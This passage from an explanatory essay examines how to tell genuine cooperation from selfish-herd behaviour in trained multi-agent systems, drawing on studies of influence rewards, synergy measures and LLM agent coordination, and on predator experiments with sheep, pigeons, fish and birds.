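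cₖ = Σⱼ D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ],

where aₖ is what agent k did, sⱼ is what agent j senses, and aⱼ is j's action. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The second set is an average over the other actions that k might have taken. For the prey that copies a random turn nine times out of ten, this again gives 0.53 bits.

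Jaques and colleagues used this quantity as an extra reward. They trained agents with separate networks on the orchard game Cleanup and on Harvest, where agents must collect apples without exhausting the supply. Agents that received the influence reward eventually collected more apples as a group than ordinary learners, and more than learners that could see others' actions but got no reward for influence. In one run of Cleanup, the rewarded agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so a neighbour that could not see the apple could tell from the movement that it was there.

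When agents could send messages, those more influenced by others also tended to earn more reward. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest, across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds. Jaques and colleagues take this as evidence that the messages were useful, because a listener trained on its own reward gains nothing by acting on a useless one. But better learning overall in some runs might explain both the better listening and the higher rewards.

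They caution that an agent may be able to influence another "in a non-cooperative way". In a swarm, for example, a prey could strongly influence its neighbour by pushing it out to the edge. Agents trained to be influential also cannot be used to test whether coordination arises from survival alone, just as a Boids flock, whose rules are written to produce flocking, cannot be used to test whether flocking does.

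### Synergy

Transfer entropy deals with one pair at a time, but a group may carry information that no single member does. Synergy is information about the group's future that only the joint state of several agents provides. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries such information. For two agents A and B and a future outcome F, the total information splits into four parts:

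I(A, B; F) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic.

Suppose two prey at the front of a group each turn left or right at random, and the group splits if they turn in different directions. Knowing one prey's turn doesn't help predict whether the group will split, but knowing both is enough. In a second group, the two leaders always turn together and the rest follow. Their turns give redundant information about the group's direction, because it can be predicted from either leader alone.

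| | Known from A alone | Known from B alone | Known from both | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders turn at random; will the group split? | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Leaders turn together; which way will the group go? | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The leaders that ignore each other have all the synergy, because the outcome depends on a comparison between them. The leaders that move as one have none because, as Riedl and Rosas explain, cloned or perfectly synchronised agents can provide only redundant information. Agents can therefore show high synergy without responding to one another, or cooperate while showing little. The selfish herd predicts no particular amount of synergy, so the experimenter has to measure it in the comparison agents.

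Synergy also complicates transfer entropy. *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* (2011) shows that conditioning on a third variable removes the information it shares with the source but adds any synergy between the two. If a prey turns left only when its neighbour and the predator are on the same side, the measure attributes to the neighbour information that the neighbour and predator carry jointly. *Information Flows?* (2015) argues for this reason that transfer entropy can overestimate information flow between two processes.

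*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) measured synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. This feedback resembles a shared predator because it can move all ten agents in the same direction without any of them considering the others.

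Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents had only the instructions for the game. In the second, they also had a persona, such as an engineer with particular hobbies. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess. Riedl compared the real guesses with guesses shuffled in two ways. Swapping guesses among agents within a round disrupted any lasting roles, and shuffling blocks of rounds disrupted the agents' adjustment to one another over time.

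In a stricter test, Riedl used a baseline of simple agents that search by halving the remaining range and ignore one another. The last two columns below give p-values from an analysis that sorted guesses into three levels instead of two.

| Condition | Groups with significant synergy | After removing time trends | Against agents that ignore one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game instructions only | 37% | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
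| With personas | 44% | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| With personas, thinking about others | 18% | 0.991 | 0.025 |

The choice of baseline reversed the result. After Riedl removed time trends, all the agents showed synergy except those told to think about others, but when the baseline was the simple agents, only those told to think about others showed it. Riedl gives more weight to the simple-agent baseline, which is stricter. This is reasonable because that baseline includes the agents' independent reactions to the feedback. Still, a p-value of 0.025 would not be significant after correcting for tests of three conditions, and success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions.

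### Changing what the agents can do

Interventions cost more because they need new runs and sometimes new training, but the selfish herd makes clearer predictions about them.

| Intervention | What the selfish herd predicts | What else could cause a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an agent's partners with selfish comparison agents | It survives as long as before, if the new partners give it as much cover | It had learned habits that fit its old partners |
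| Hide neighbours' headings | Spacing and survival stay the same, if positions are all that matter | Headings help an agent to keep up with a moving group |
| Offer an action that protects a neighbour at the actor's expense | Agents stop using it once they have learned what it costs | Learning is unfinished, or the neighbour repays the help |

Replacing a trained prey's partners can show whether they provide anything besides cover. In Hamilton's geometry, a neighbour's value as cover depends on where it is, not why it is there. Suppose the prey survives 600 steps among its usual nine partners but 500 among nine selfish agents, even when its domain of danger is the same size. The usual partners must have been providing something else, which could be warnings or a convention such as always breaking to the left. To tell these apart, the experimenter can bring in partners that had the same training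 from a different random seed, which should be just as helpful but may have different conventions. If the prey survives about 600 steps with them, a lost convention is unlikely to explain the drop to 500. The experimenter should also replace one trained prey with a selfish one and record how long the other nine survive, because cooperation has to benefit others.

In *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018) simulated three predators chasing one faster prey, and replaced one of the predators. All three predators received a reward whenever any of them touched the prey, and their critics received every agent's observations and actions during training. After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers compared the trained predators with two hand-written kinds. Chasers headed straight for the prey and ignored one another.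 Spring predators also headed straight for the prey, but simulated springs tied them together.

Three predators chasing the same prey will move alike whether or not they coordinate. To remove the prey's influence on one predator, the researchers made it swing like a double pendulum instead of chasing. They then tested whether its motion affected the other two, using convergent cross mapping, a method from ecology for detecting traces of one movement in the record of another.

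| Predators | Average reward score | Influence of the replaced partner |
|---|---|---|
| Chasers | 1.85 | None detectable |
| Spring | 4.29 | Strong |
| Trained | 13.70 | Barely more than for Chasers |

The trained predators scored highest but showed almost no sign of responding to their partner, so neither a team reward nor success at a group task is evidence of coordination. The method can detect influence when it exists, as it did with the Spring predators. However, the trained predators had never met a partner that swung like a pendulum, so they may have ignored it even though they would respond to one that hunted. A replacement that behaves more like a normal partner would make the test fairer.

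One test is to hide neighbours' headings from the agents. An agent's domain of danger depends only on positions, so an agent that seeks only a small domain has no immediate use for headings. Mi and colleagues retrained prey without their neighbours' headings, and the prey still lined up, which is consistent with the selfish herd. Mi and colleagues also found that the nearest predator's position affected a prey's turning more than anything else the prey sensed.

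Replacing the neighbours' headings given to a trained network with headings recorded at other moments tests whether the prey use that information. This is better than setting the headings to zero, which may simply mean "facing east". To find out whether the prey need headings at all, they would have to be retrained without them. If survival falls after the replacement, the prey were using the headings, but perhaps only to predict where cover would be next. Making the same replacement for the selfish comparison agents would show how much of the fall that prediction explains.

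An experimenter can test whether prey help others at their own risk by adding a signal to the available actions and resuming training with the original rewards. Suppose signalling raises a prey's own chance of capture in the next attack from 2% to 3% and lowers its nearest neighbour's from 6% to 1%. Prey rewarded only for their own survival should learn not to signal, because signalling raises their risk by one percentage point. A team reward favours signalling because the signal lowers the pair's combined risk by four points.

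The experimenter can then weaken the signal so that it lowers the neighbour's risk only from 6% to 5.5%. Signalling now raises the combined risk by half a percentage point, so even a team reward should discourage it. Prey that keep signalling equally often after further training are not responding to the benefit, and have probably not learned what the signal does. Replacing each captured prey immediately also matters, because otherwise a prey might protect a neighbour to keep it as cover.

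Because the prey have to learn to use the signal, the test shows whether their training can reward help, not why they clustered. Waibel and colleagues' robots and Taylor-Davies and colleagues' feeding agents could help others in ways that left the helper worse off, but those experiments did not involve prey that gather for cover.

### What recent studies have used as a baseline

None of the studies by Barton, Jaques, Riedl and their colleagues used a selfish-herd baseline, nor did the 2026 studies described here. Barton and colleagues' Chasers are the hunting equivalent of flee-only agents. Riedl's simple agents respond to shared feedback but have no private interest in being near one another, because a guessing game gives them none.

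*Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) comes closer by comparing trained populations of cooperators and defectors with populations that follow written rules for seeking resources. When only the cooperators followed a rule, they had higher clustering scores (39.9 and 51.3 under two versions of the rule) than trained cooperators did (24.6). Seeking resources was therefore enough to explain clustering. Trained populations also formed moving bands, while none of the six rule-following populations travelled together. The paper attributes the bands to what cooperators and defectors learn from each other. But the rules treated left and right alike and had no preferred direction, so a directional bias in the trained policies might also have contributed.

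Two studies of language-model agents show the value of removing only the link between agents. In one of them, *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), two of four agents held complementary halves of a calculation, and nobody had told them that other agents existed. One control gave each agent a private store, which removed only the sharing. One model's agents coordinated through the shared store in 50 of 50 trials, but in only 1 of 50 after the researchers deleted an instruction to check the workspace again before submitting. An agent that reads a partner's result to finish its own task has a selfish reason to do so, and the partner's contribution may be a by-product.

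*How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) found no detectable benefit from giving agents a channel for sharing what they had learned. Random variation between runs also differed across models and tasks. An experimenter studying a swarm can measure this variation by comparing two sets of runs with the same selfish agents, and should repeat the measurement whenever the arena or the predator changes.

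## What tests on sheep, pigeons and fish teach about reading the result

Biologists who test the selfish herd on real animals cannot retrain the animals or hide their neighbours from view. They have to infer from the animals' movements why the animals gather, and they have disagreed about what those movements mean. Researchers can disagree in the same ways about a simulated swarm.

### Forty-six sheep and a dog

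In *Selfish-herd behaviour of sheep under threat*, King, Wilson and colleagues (2012) used GPS to record how a flock reacted to an approaching herding dog. According to Scientific American's *Lambs on the Lam Suggest Selfishness Motivates Herd Behavior*, 46 sheep and one Australian Kelpie wore trackers, and in all three trials the sheep ran rapidly towards the middle of the flock. King and colleagues reproduced this strong attraction to the centre with a simple mathematical model and took the behaviour as support for Hamilton.

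Some of the crowding could have come from sheep running away from the dog. Suppose four sheep stand in a line 10, 12, 14 and 16 m from a dog, and each runs directly away from it at 4 m per second if the dog is within 12 m. The first two run and the others stand still. Half a second later the sheep are at 12, 14, 14 and 16 m. The flock has shrunk from 6 m to 4 m across, although no sheep has responded to another.

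Scientific American reports that the real sheep started running when the dog approached the midpoint of their neighbours, rather than when it came within a fixed distance. This suggests that they were taking one another's positions into account.

Sheep on the far side of the flock from the dog would provide the clearest evidence of whether sheep are fleeing or seeking cover. A sheep between the dog and the centre moves towards the centre either way. A sheep on the far side moves away from the centre if it is fleeing, but towards both the centre and the dog if it is seeking cover. An experimenter with simulated prey should therefore analyse those on the far side separately.

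The dog was not trying to eat the sheep, and the sheep may have been used to being herded. The researchers thought the sheep's response was consistent enough to represent a real encounter with a predator. But three trials with one dog are a small sample, regardless of how many sheep took part.

### Pigeons and a robotic falcon

Sankey, Storms and colleagues (2021) got a different result with homing pigeons in *Absence of "selfish herd" dynamics in bird flocks under threat*. They flew a remote-controlled model peregrine falcon at flocks released about 5 km from home. GPS loggers on the pigeons and the model recorded their positions five times a second. The model chased the flock on 27 flights and was absent from 16 control flights. Small flocks had 8 to 10 birds and large ones 27 to 34.

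The researchers analysed what predicted each pigeon's next turn. In simplified form, their model was

turn = a × (turn needed to face the flock's centre) + b × (turn needed to match neighbours' heading) + other influences,

where the other influences included the direction of home and the wind. If pigeons crowd inwards when threatened, a should be larger on chased flights than on control flights. The t-values below are estimates divided by their standard errors, and values beyond about ±2 are significant at the usual 5% threshold.

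| What the researchers tested | t | p |
|---|---|---|
| Turning in response to the falcon's heading (negative means away) | −14.02 | below 0.001 |
| Change in the pull towards the centre under threat | −0.50 | 0.614 |
| Change in alignment under threat | −2.27 | 0.024 |
| Change in alignment, leaving out approaches closer than 40 m | −0.22 | 0.824 |

The pigeons clearly noticed the falcon, because they turned away from its direction of flight. But they were no more drawn to the flock's centre than on control flights. Their tendency to align was about a third weaker under threat, probably because birds split off when the falcon came very close. Sankey and colleagues concluded that the selfish herd may be the wrong framework for fast, highly synchronised groups.

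The researchers also considered whether pigeons stay out of the centre to avoid collisions. The result was the same when they left out moments at which turning inwards would probably have brought a bird within 0.8 m of a neighbour. Tracking a falcon and several flockmates at once may also be too demanding, an explanation the researchers found less convincing but could not exclude.

### What the missing rise can rule out

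The pigeons turned towards the centre with or without the falcon. The researchers found no increase under threat, but their estimate doesn't rule one out. In the supplementary statistics, a, the strength of the pull towards the centre, is 0.007 on control flights and changes by −0.002 under threat, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.003. The pull could therefore have vanished under threat or grown by about 40%.

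The pigeons may also have been wary during the control flights, even though no falcon appeared, because all of these flights took place after the first days of chases and over the same common. Flying some control flights before the first chase would have helped to separate the effect of a falcon from the effect of expecting one.

Trained agents raise a similar problem. If an experimenter removes the predator after training, even agents without memory still follow a policy they learned with a predator present. They may stay close together all the time in case one appears. If their spacing doesn't change when the predator is removed, that would still be compatible with a selfish herd.

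Heading for the centre is also only one selfish rule; Hamilton's animals approach their nearest neighbour instead. The supplementary statistics suggest that, in small groups, chased pigeons flew closer to their nearest neighbours than unchased ones did. The difference shrank as groups grew and reversed at roughly 16 birds. This is weak evidence for Hamilton's rule, but it shows that the conclusion can depend on what researchers measure.

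Most importantly, the centre may not have been any safer. Sankey and colleagues took recorded moments from the chases and calculated where a bird would have ended up if it had turned towards the centre, aligned with its neighbours or turned away from the falcon's heading. Moving towards the centre put a bird no farther from the falcon, relative to its flockmates, than aligning did, although the estimate was imprecise. If moving towards the centre brings no advantage, a selfish pigeon has no reason to do it, so we cannot judge whether a pigeon is selfish from its failure to do so.

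The researchers acknowledge that distance from the falcon is an imperfect measure of danger. Turning away from the falcon's heading could bring a pigeon closer to the falcon than aligning would, but a sharp turn can also make a faster predator overshoot. In a simulation, the experimenter can replay the same moment many times with each choice and count how often the predator catches the agent.

The difference between the sheep and the pigeons may also come from their surroundings. Sankey and colleagues note that fish can slow down and form an almost stationary cluster that shelters those in the middle, while most birds would stall. They also suggest that tank walls favour crowding, because aligned fish speed up and run into them. The evidence from mammals, they add, comes from relatively enclosed spaces. An experimenter can test the effect of enclosure by training the same agents in a small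 walled arena and in a much larger one.

### Were the pigeons selfless?

Royal Holloway's press release on the study, *New findings show pigeons act selflessly when under threat* (2021), describes a "collaborative group effort" to keep the falcon from claiming a single victim, in which the pigeons all aligned with one another away from the danger.

The data do not support this description of the pigeons as selfless. They aligned strongly on both kinds of flight, so alignment was not a special response to the threat, and it weakened when the falcon came close. In *Collective behaviour*, a commentary on the study, Farine (2021) gives almost the opposite summary, writing that the pigeons "move away from their flock when faced with an imminent attack". When avoiding the falcon and aligning with the flock required opposite turns, the birds gave more weight to avoiding the falcon the closer it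 was.

Sankey and colleagues use more careful language in the paper itself. They call alignment "mutualistic" and suggest that it is beneficial when individual and collective interests largely coincide. West and colleagues would call this mutual benefit. It would also be cooperation if evolution had favoured alignment partly because it helps other birds, but the flight paths cannot show whether it did.

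In the press release, Sankey argues that Hamilton's theory assumes at least one victim, whereas many real attacks fail, so behaviour that helps the whole group escape can evolve. This is a good objection to treating every herd as a contest over who gets eaten. But a bird that aligns with its flockmates also protects itself by making the attack less likely to succeed, so their safety may be a by-product.

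Other evidence also suggests that alignment can serve the individual. In the simulations in *'Selfish herders' finish last in mobile animal groups* (Sankey, 2022), animals that aligned with their neighbours avoided the dangerous back of a fleeing herd and, under a wide range of conditions, did better than animals that crowded together. Jolles and colleagues found that pike were more likely to target fish that were poorly aligned with their neighbours. They estimated that being 30° further out of line raised a fish's odds of being the target by about half. In Yang and Schmickl's simulation, agents selected only for their own cover ended up travelling together.

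Flying with just one other pigeon raises a bird's work rate by 18%. Sankey and colleagues take the pigeons' willingness to fly together despite this extra effort as a sign that flocking protects them. If the safety a bird gains makes up for its extra effort, it is not making a sacrifice by joining the flock.

### The same pattern from a simpler rule

The pigeons also turned away from the falcon more often as it came closer, as if escape mattered more to them at short range. Papadopoulou, Hildenbrandt and colleagues (2022), in *Self-organization of collective escape in pigeon flocks*, showed that birds could produce this pattern without any such change in priorities. Three of these researchers, including Sankey, had also worked on the original experiment.

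Each simulated pigeon responded to its seven nearest neighbours. The force aligning it with them had a weight of 10, and the force turning it towards their centre had a weight of 2.5. Another force, with a constant weight of 2, turned it away from the predator's heading. The pigeons had no information about the predator's distance. The researchers ran 1,000 simulated hunts with this escape rule and 1,000 in which the pigeons ignored the predator.

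With the escape rule, pigeons turned away more often when the predator was closer, as the real birds did (p = 0.001). When they ignored it, distance made no difference (p = 0.87). The explanation lies in how a turn develops:

1. At first the predator follows from behind, flying in almost the same direction as the flock. A small change in a pigeon's heading can switch its best escape from left to right, so the pigeons keep changing direction and disagree with one another.
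2. A few pigeons begin to turn and their neighbours align with them. The angle between the flock's heading and the predator's grows.
3. Small changes in heading no longer switch the escape direction, so more of the flock turns the same way for longer. By this time the predator is close.

The link between distance and turning therefore depends on how the attack has unfolded up to that point. When Papadopoulou and colleagues started the predator 5 m from the flock and let it fall behind, the pattern disappeared (p = 0.17), because the flock had no time to agree on a direction.

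The model explains less about the dispute over selfishness. The researchers built in strong alignment and weak attraction to the centre, so the model cannot explain why real pigeons have those tendencies or show whether attraction should rise under threat. Its predator never catches anything, and its simulated pigeons neither learn nor evolve. But it shows that a simple rule for fleeing, combined with ordinary flocking, is enough to produce an escape that looks collectively organised.

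An experimenter with a trained network can test the original interpretation by changing only the predator's distance in the network's input and recording which turn the agent chooses. If the turn stays the same, the agent has no distance-dependent escape rule in that situation, regardless of the pattern in its tracks.

Sankey and colleagues estimated that a pigeon responds to 7 neighbours in small flocks and 29 in large ones, and used these numbers to calculate the centre each bird might head for. When Papadopoulou and colleagues applied the same estimation method to simulated flocks, it failed to recover the number they had programmed. The centre used for the large flocks may therefore not be the one that matters to a pigeon. Anyone who infers rules from tracks should first try the method on agents whose rules are known.

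### Which prey do predators choose?

Tests of movement show where animals go under threat, but Hamilton's theory also depends on whether going there makes them safer. Quinn and Cresswell (2006), in *Testing domains of danger in the selfish herd*, examined this in the wild by analysing videos of sparrowhawks attacking flocks of redshanks, a wading bird, from woodland beside a saltmarsh. The targeted redshanks were 35% more widely spaced than their nearest untargeted neighbours, after allowing for distance from the hawk. If an animal's domain of danger grows with the square of its spacing, a 35% difference makes the domain about 80% larger.

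Targeted redshanks also took twice as long to take off, but this no longer helped to predict the target once the analysis included spacing. Comparing neighbours avoids many of the problems of comparing birds at the edge of a flock with those at its centre, which differ in several ways at once. The redshanks also stood closer together on the riskiest side of the flock, which suggests they were compensating for the danger there.

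An experimenter who copies this comparison needs to choose the measure of spacing carefully. Suppose three agents stand on a line at 0, 1 and 4 m, and each agent's spacing is the distance to its nearest neighbour. Their spacings are 1, 1 and 3 m, an average of 1.67 m, but the nearest neighbour of each agent has a spacing of 1 m. A predator that picked victims at random would therefore appear to choose agents spaced, on average, 67% more widely than their neighbours. The bias always runs in this direction, because an agent's nearest neighbour can never have a larger spacing than the agent itself. Making the same comparison for randomly chosen agents shows how large a difference to expect by chance.

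Choosing what to control for can be just as important. Jolles and colleagues found that a small limited domain of danger protected shiners from pike, but domain size was no longer a significant predictor once the analysis included each fish's rank by distance from the pike. In 73% of attacks on the main school, the pike struck at the nearest fish within its reach.

This is not evidence against Hamilton's model. In the model, a large domain is dangerous because the animal in it is more often the prey nearest the predator. An analysis that already accounts for which prey is nearest may therefore find no further effect of domain size. The redshanks' spacing was still related to their risk after a control for distance from the hawk, which suggests that hawks may also find widely spaced birds easier to single out.

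Over repeated encounters, the shiners increasingly avoided the area in front of the pike's head, and the pike had to attack from farther away, but the spacing between the shiners did not change significantly. This is relevant to learning agents because it shows that experience with a predator can teach prey to keep away from its mouth without teaching them to stay closer together.

Kersh-Mellor, Montgomery and McLellan (2024), in *Selfish herd effects in aggregated caterpillars and their interaction with warning signals*, removed the prey's behaviour by using artificial caterpillars made of paper tubes with bitter-tasting mealworms inside. They left them on 160 platforms in woods near Bristol. Each platform held a group of 12, with six on the edge and six inside, and one isolated caterpillar about 4 cm away. Wild birds could easily reach all of them. After 24 hours, the inner caterpillars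 had survived better than those on the edge (p < 0.001), which had done no better than the isolated ones (p = 0.80).

The caterpillars could not move, so the difference must have come from the birds' choices. The result suggests that being surrounded helps, but caterpillars on the edge of a group got no detectable benefit from being in it. Selfish prey facing such predators would have a reason to push inwards as well as to join a group.

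A high attack rate on exposed prey does not always indicate a preference. Lone bats drew far more than their share of attacks from hawks, but *Raptors avoid the confusion effect by targeting fixed points* found no sign that the hawks steered after individual bats, so they may simply have met lone bats first. In that study, the hawks succeeded in 38% of attacks on lone bats and 22% of attacks on the column, whereas Brighton and colleagues had found a higher success rate against the column. Neither difference was significant, and the later study included only eight attacks on lone bats.

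An experimenter can read a scripted predator's targeting rule in its program. If the predator learned to hunt, motionless dummies can serve the same purpose as the paper caterpillars. The experimenter places one dummy alone, several on the edge of a group and several inside it, all equally far from the predator, and records which it attacks across many trials with different layouts. If the predator prefers exposed dummies, selfish prey have a reason to get inside the group. If it has no preference but still catches more exposed prey in ordinary runs, the likely causes are its route into the group and the prey's own movements.
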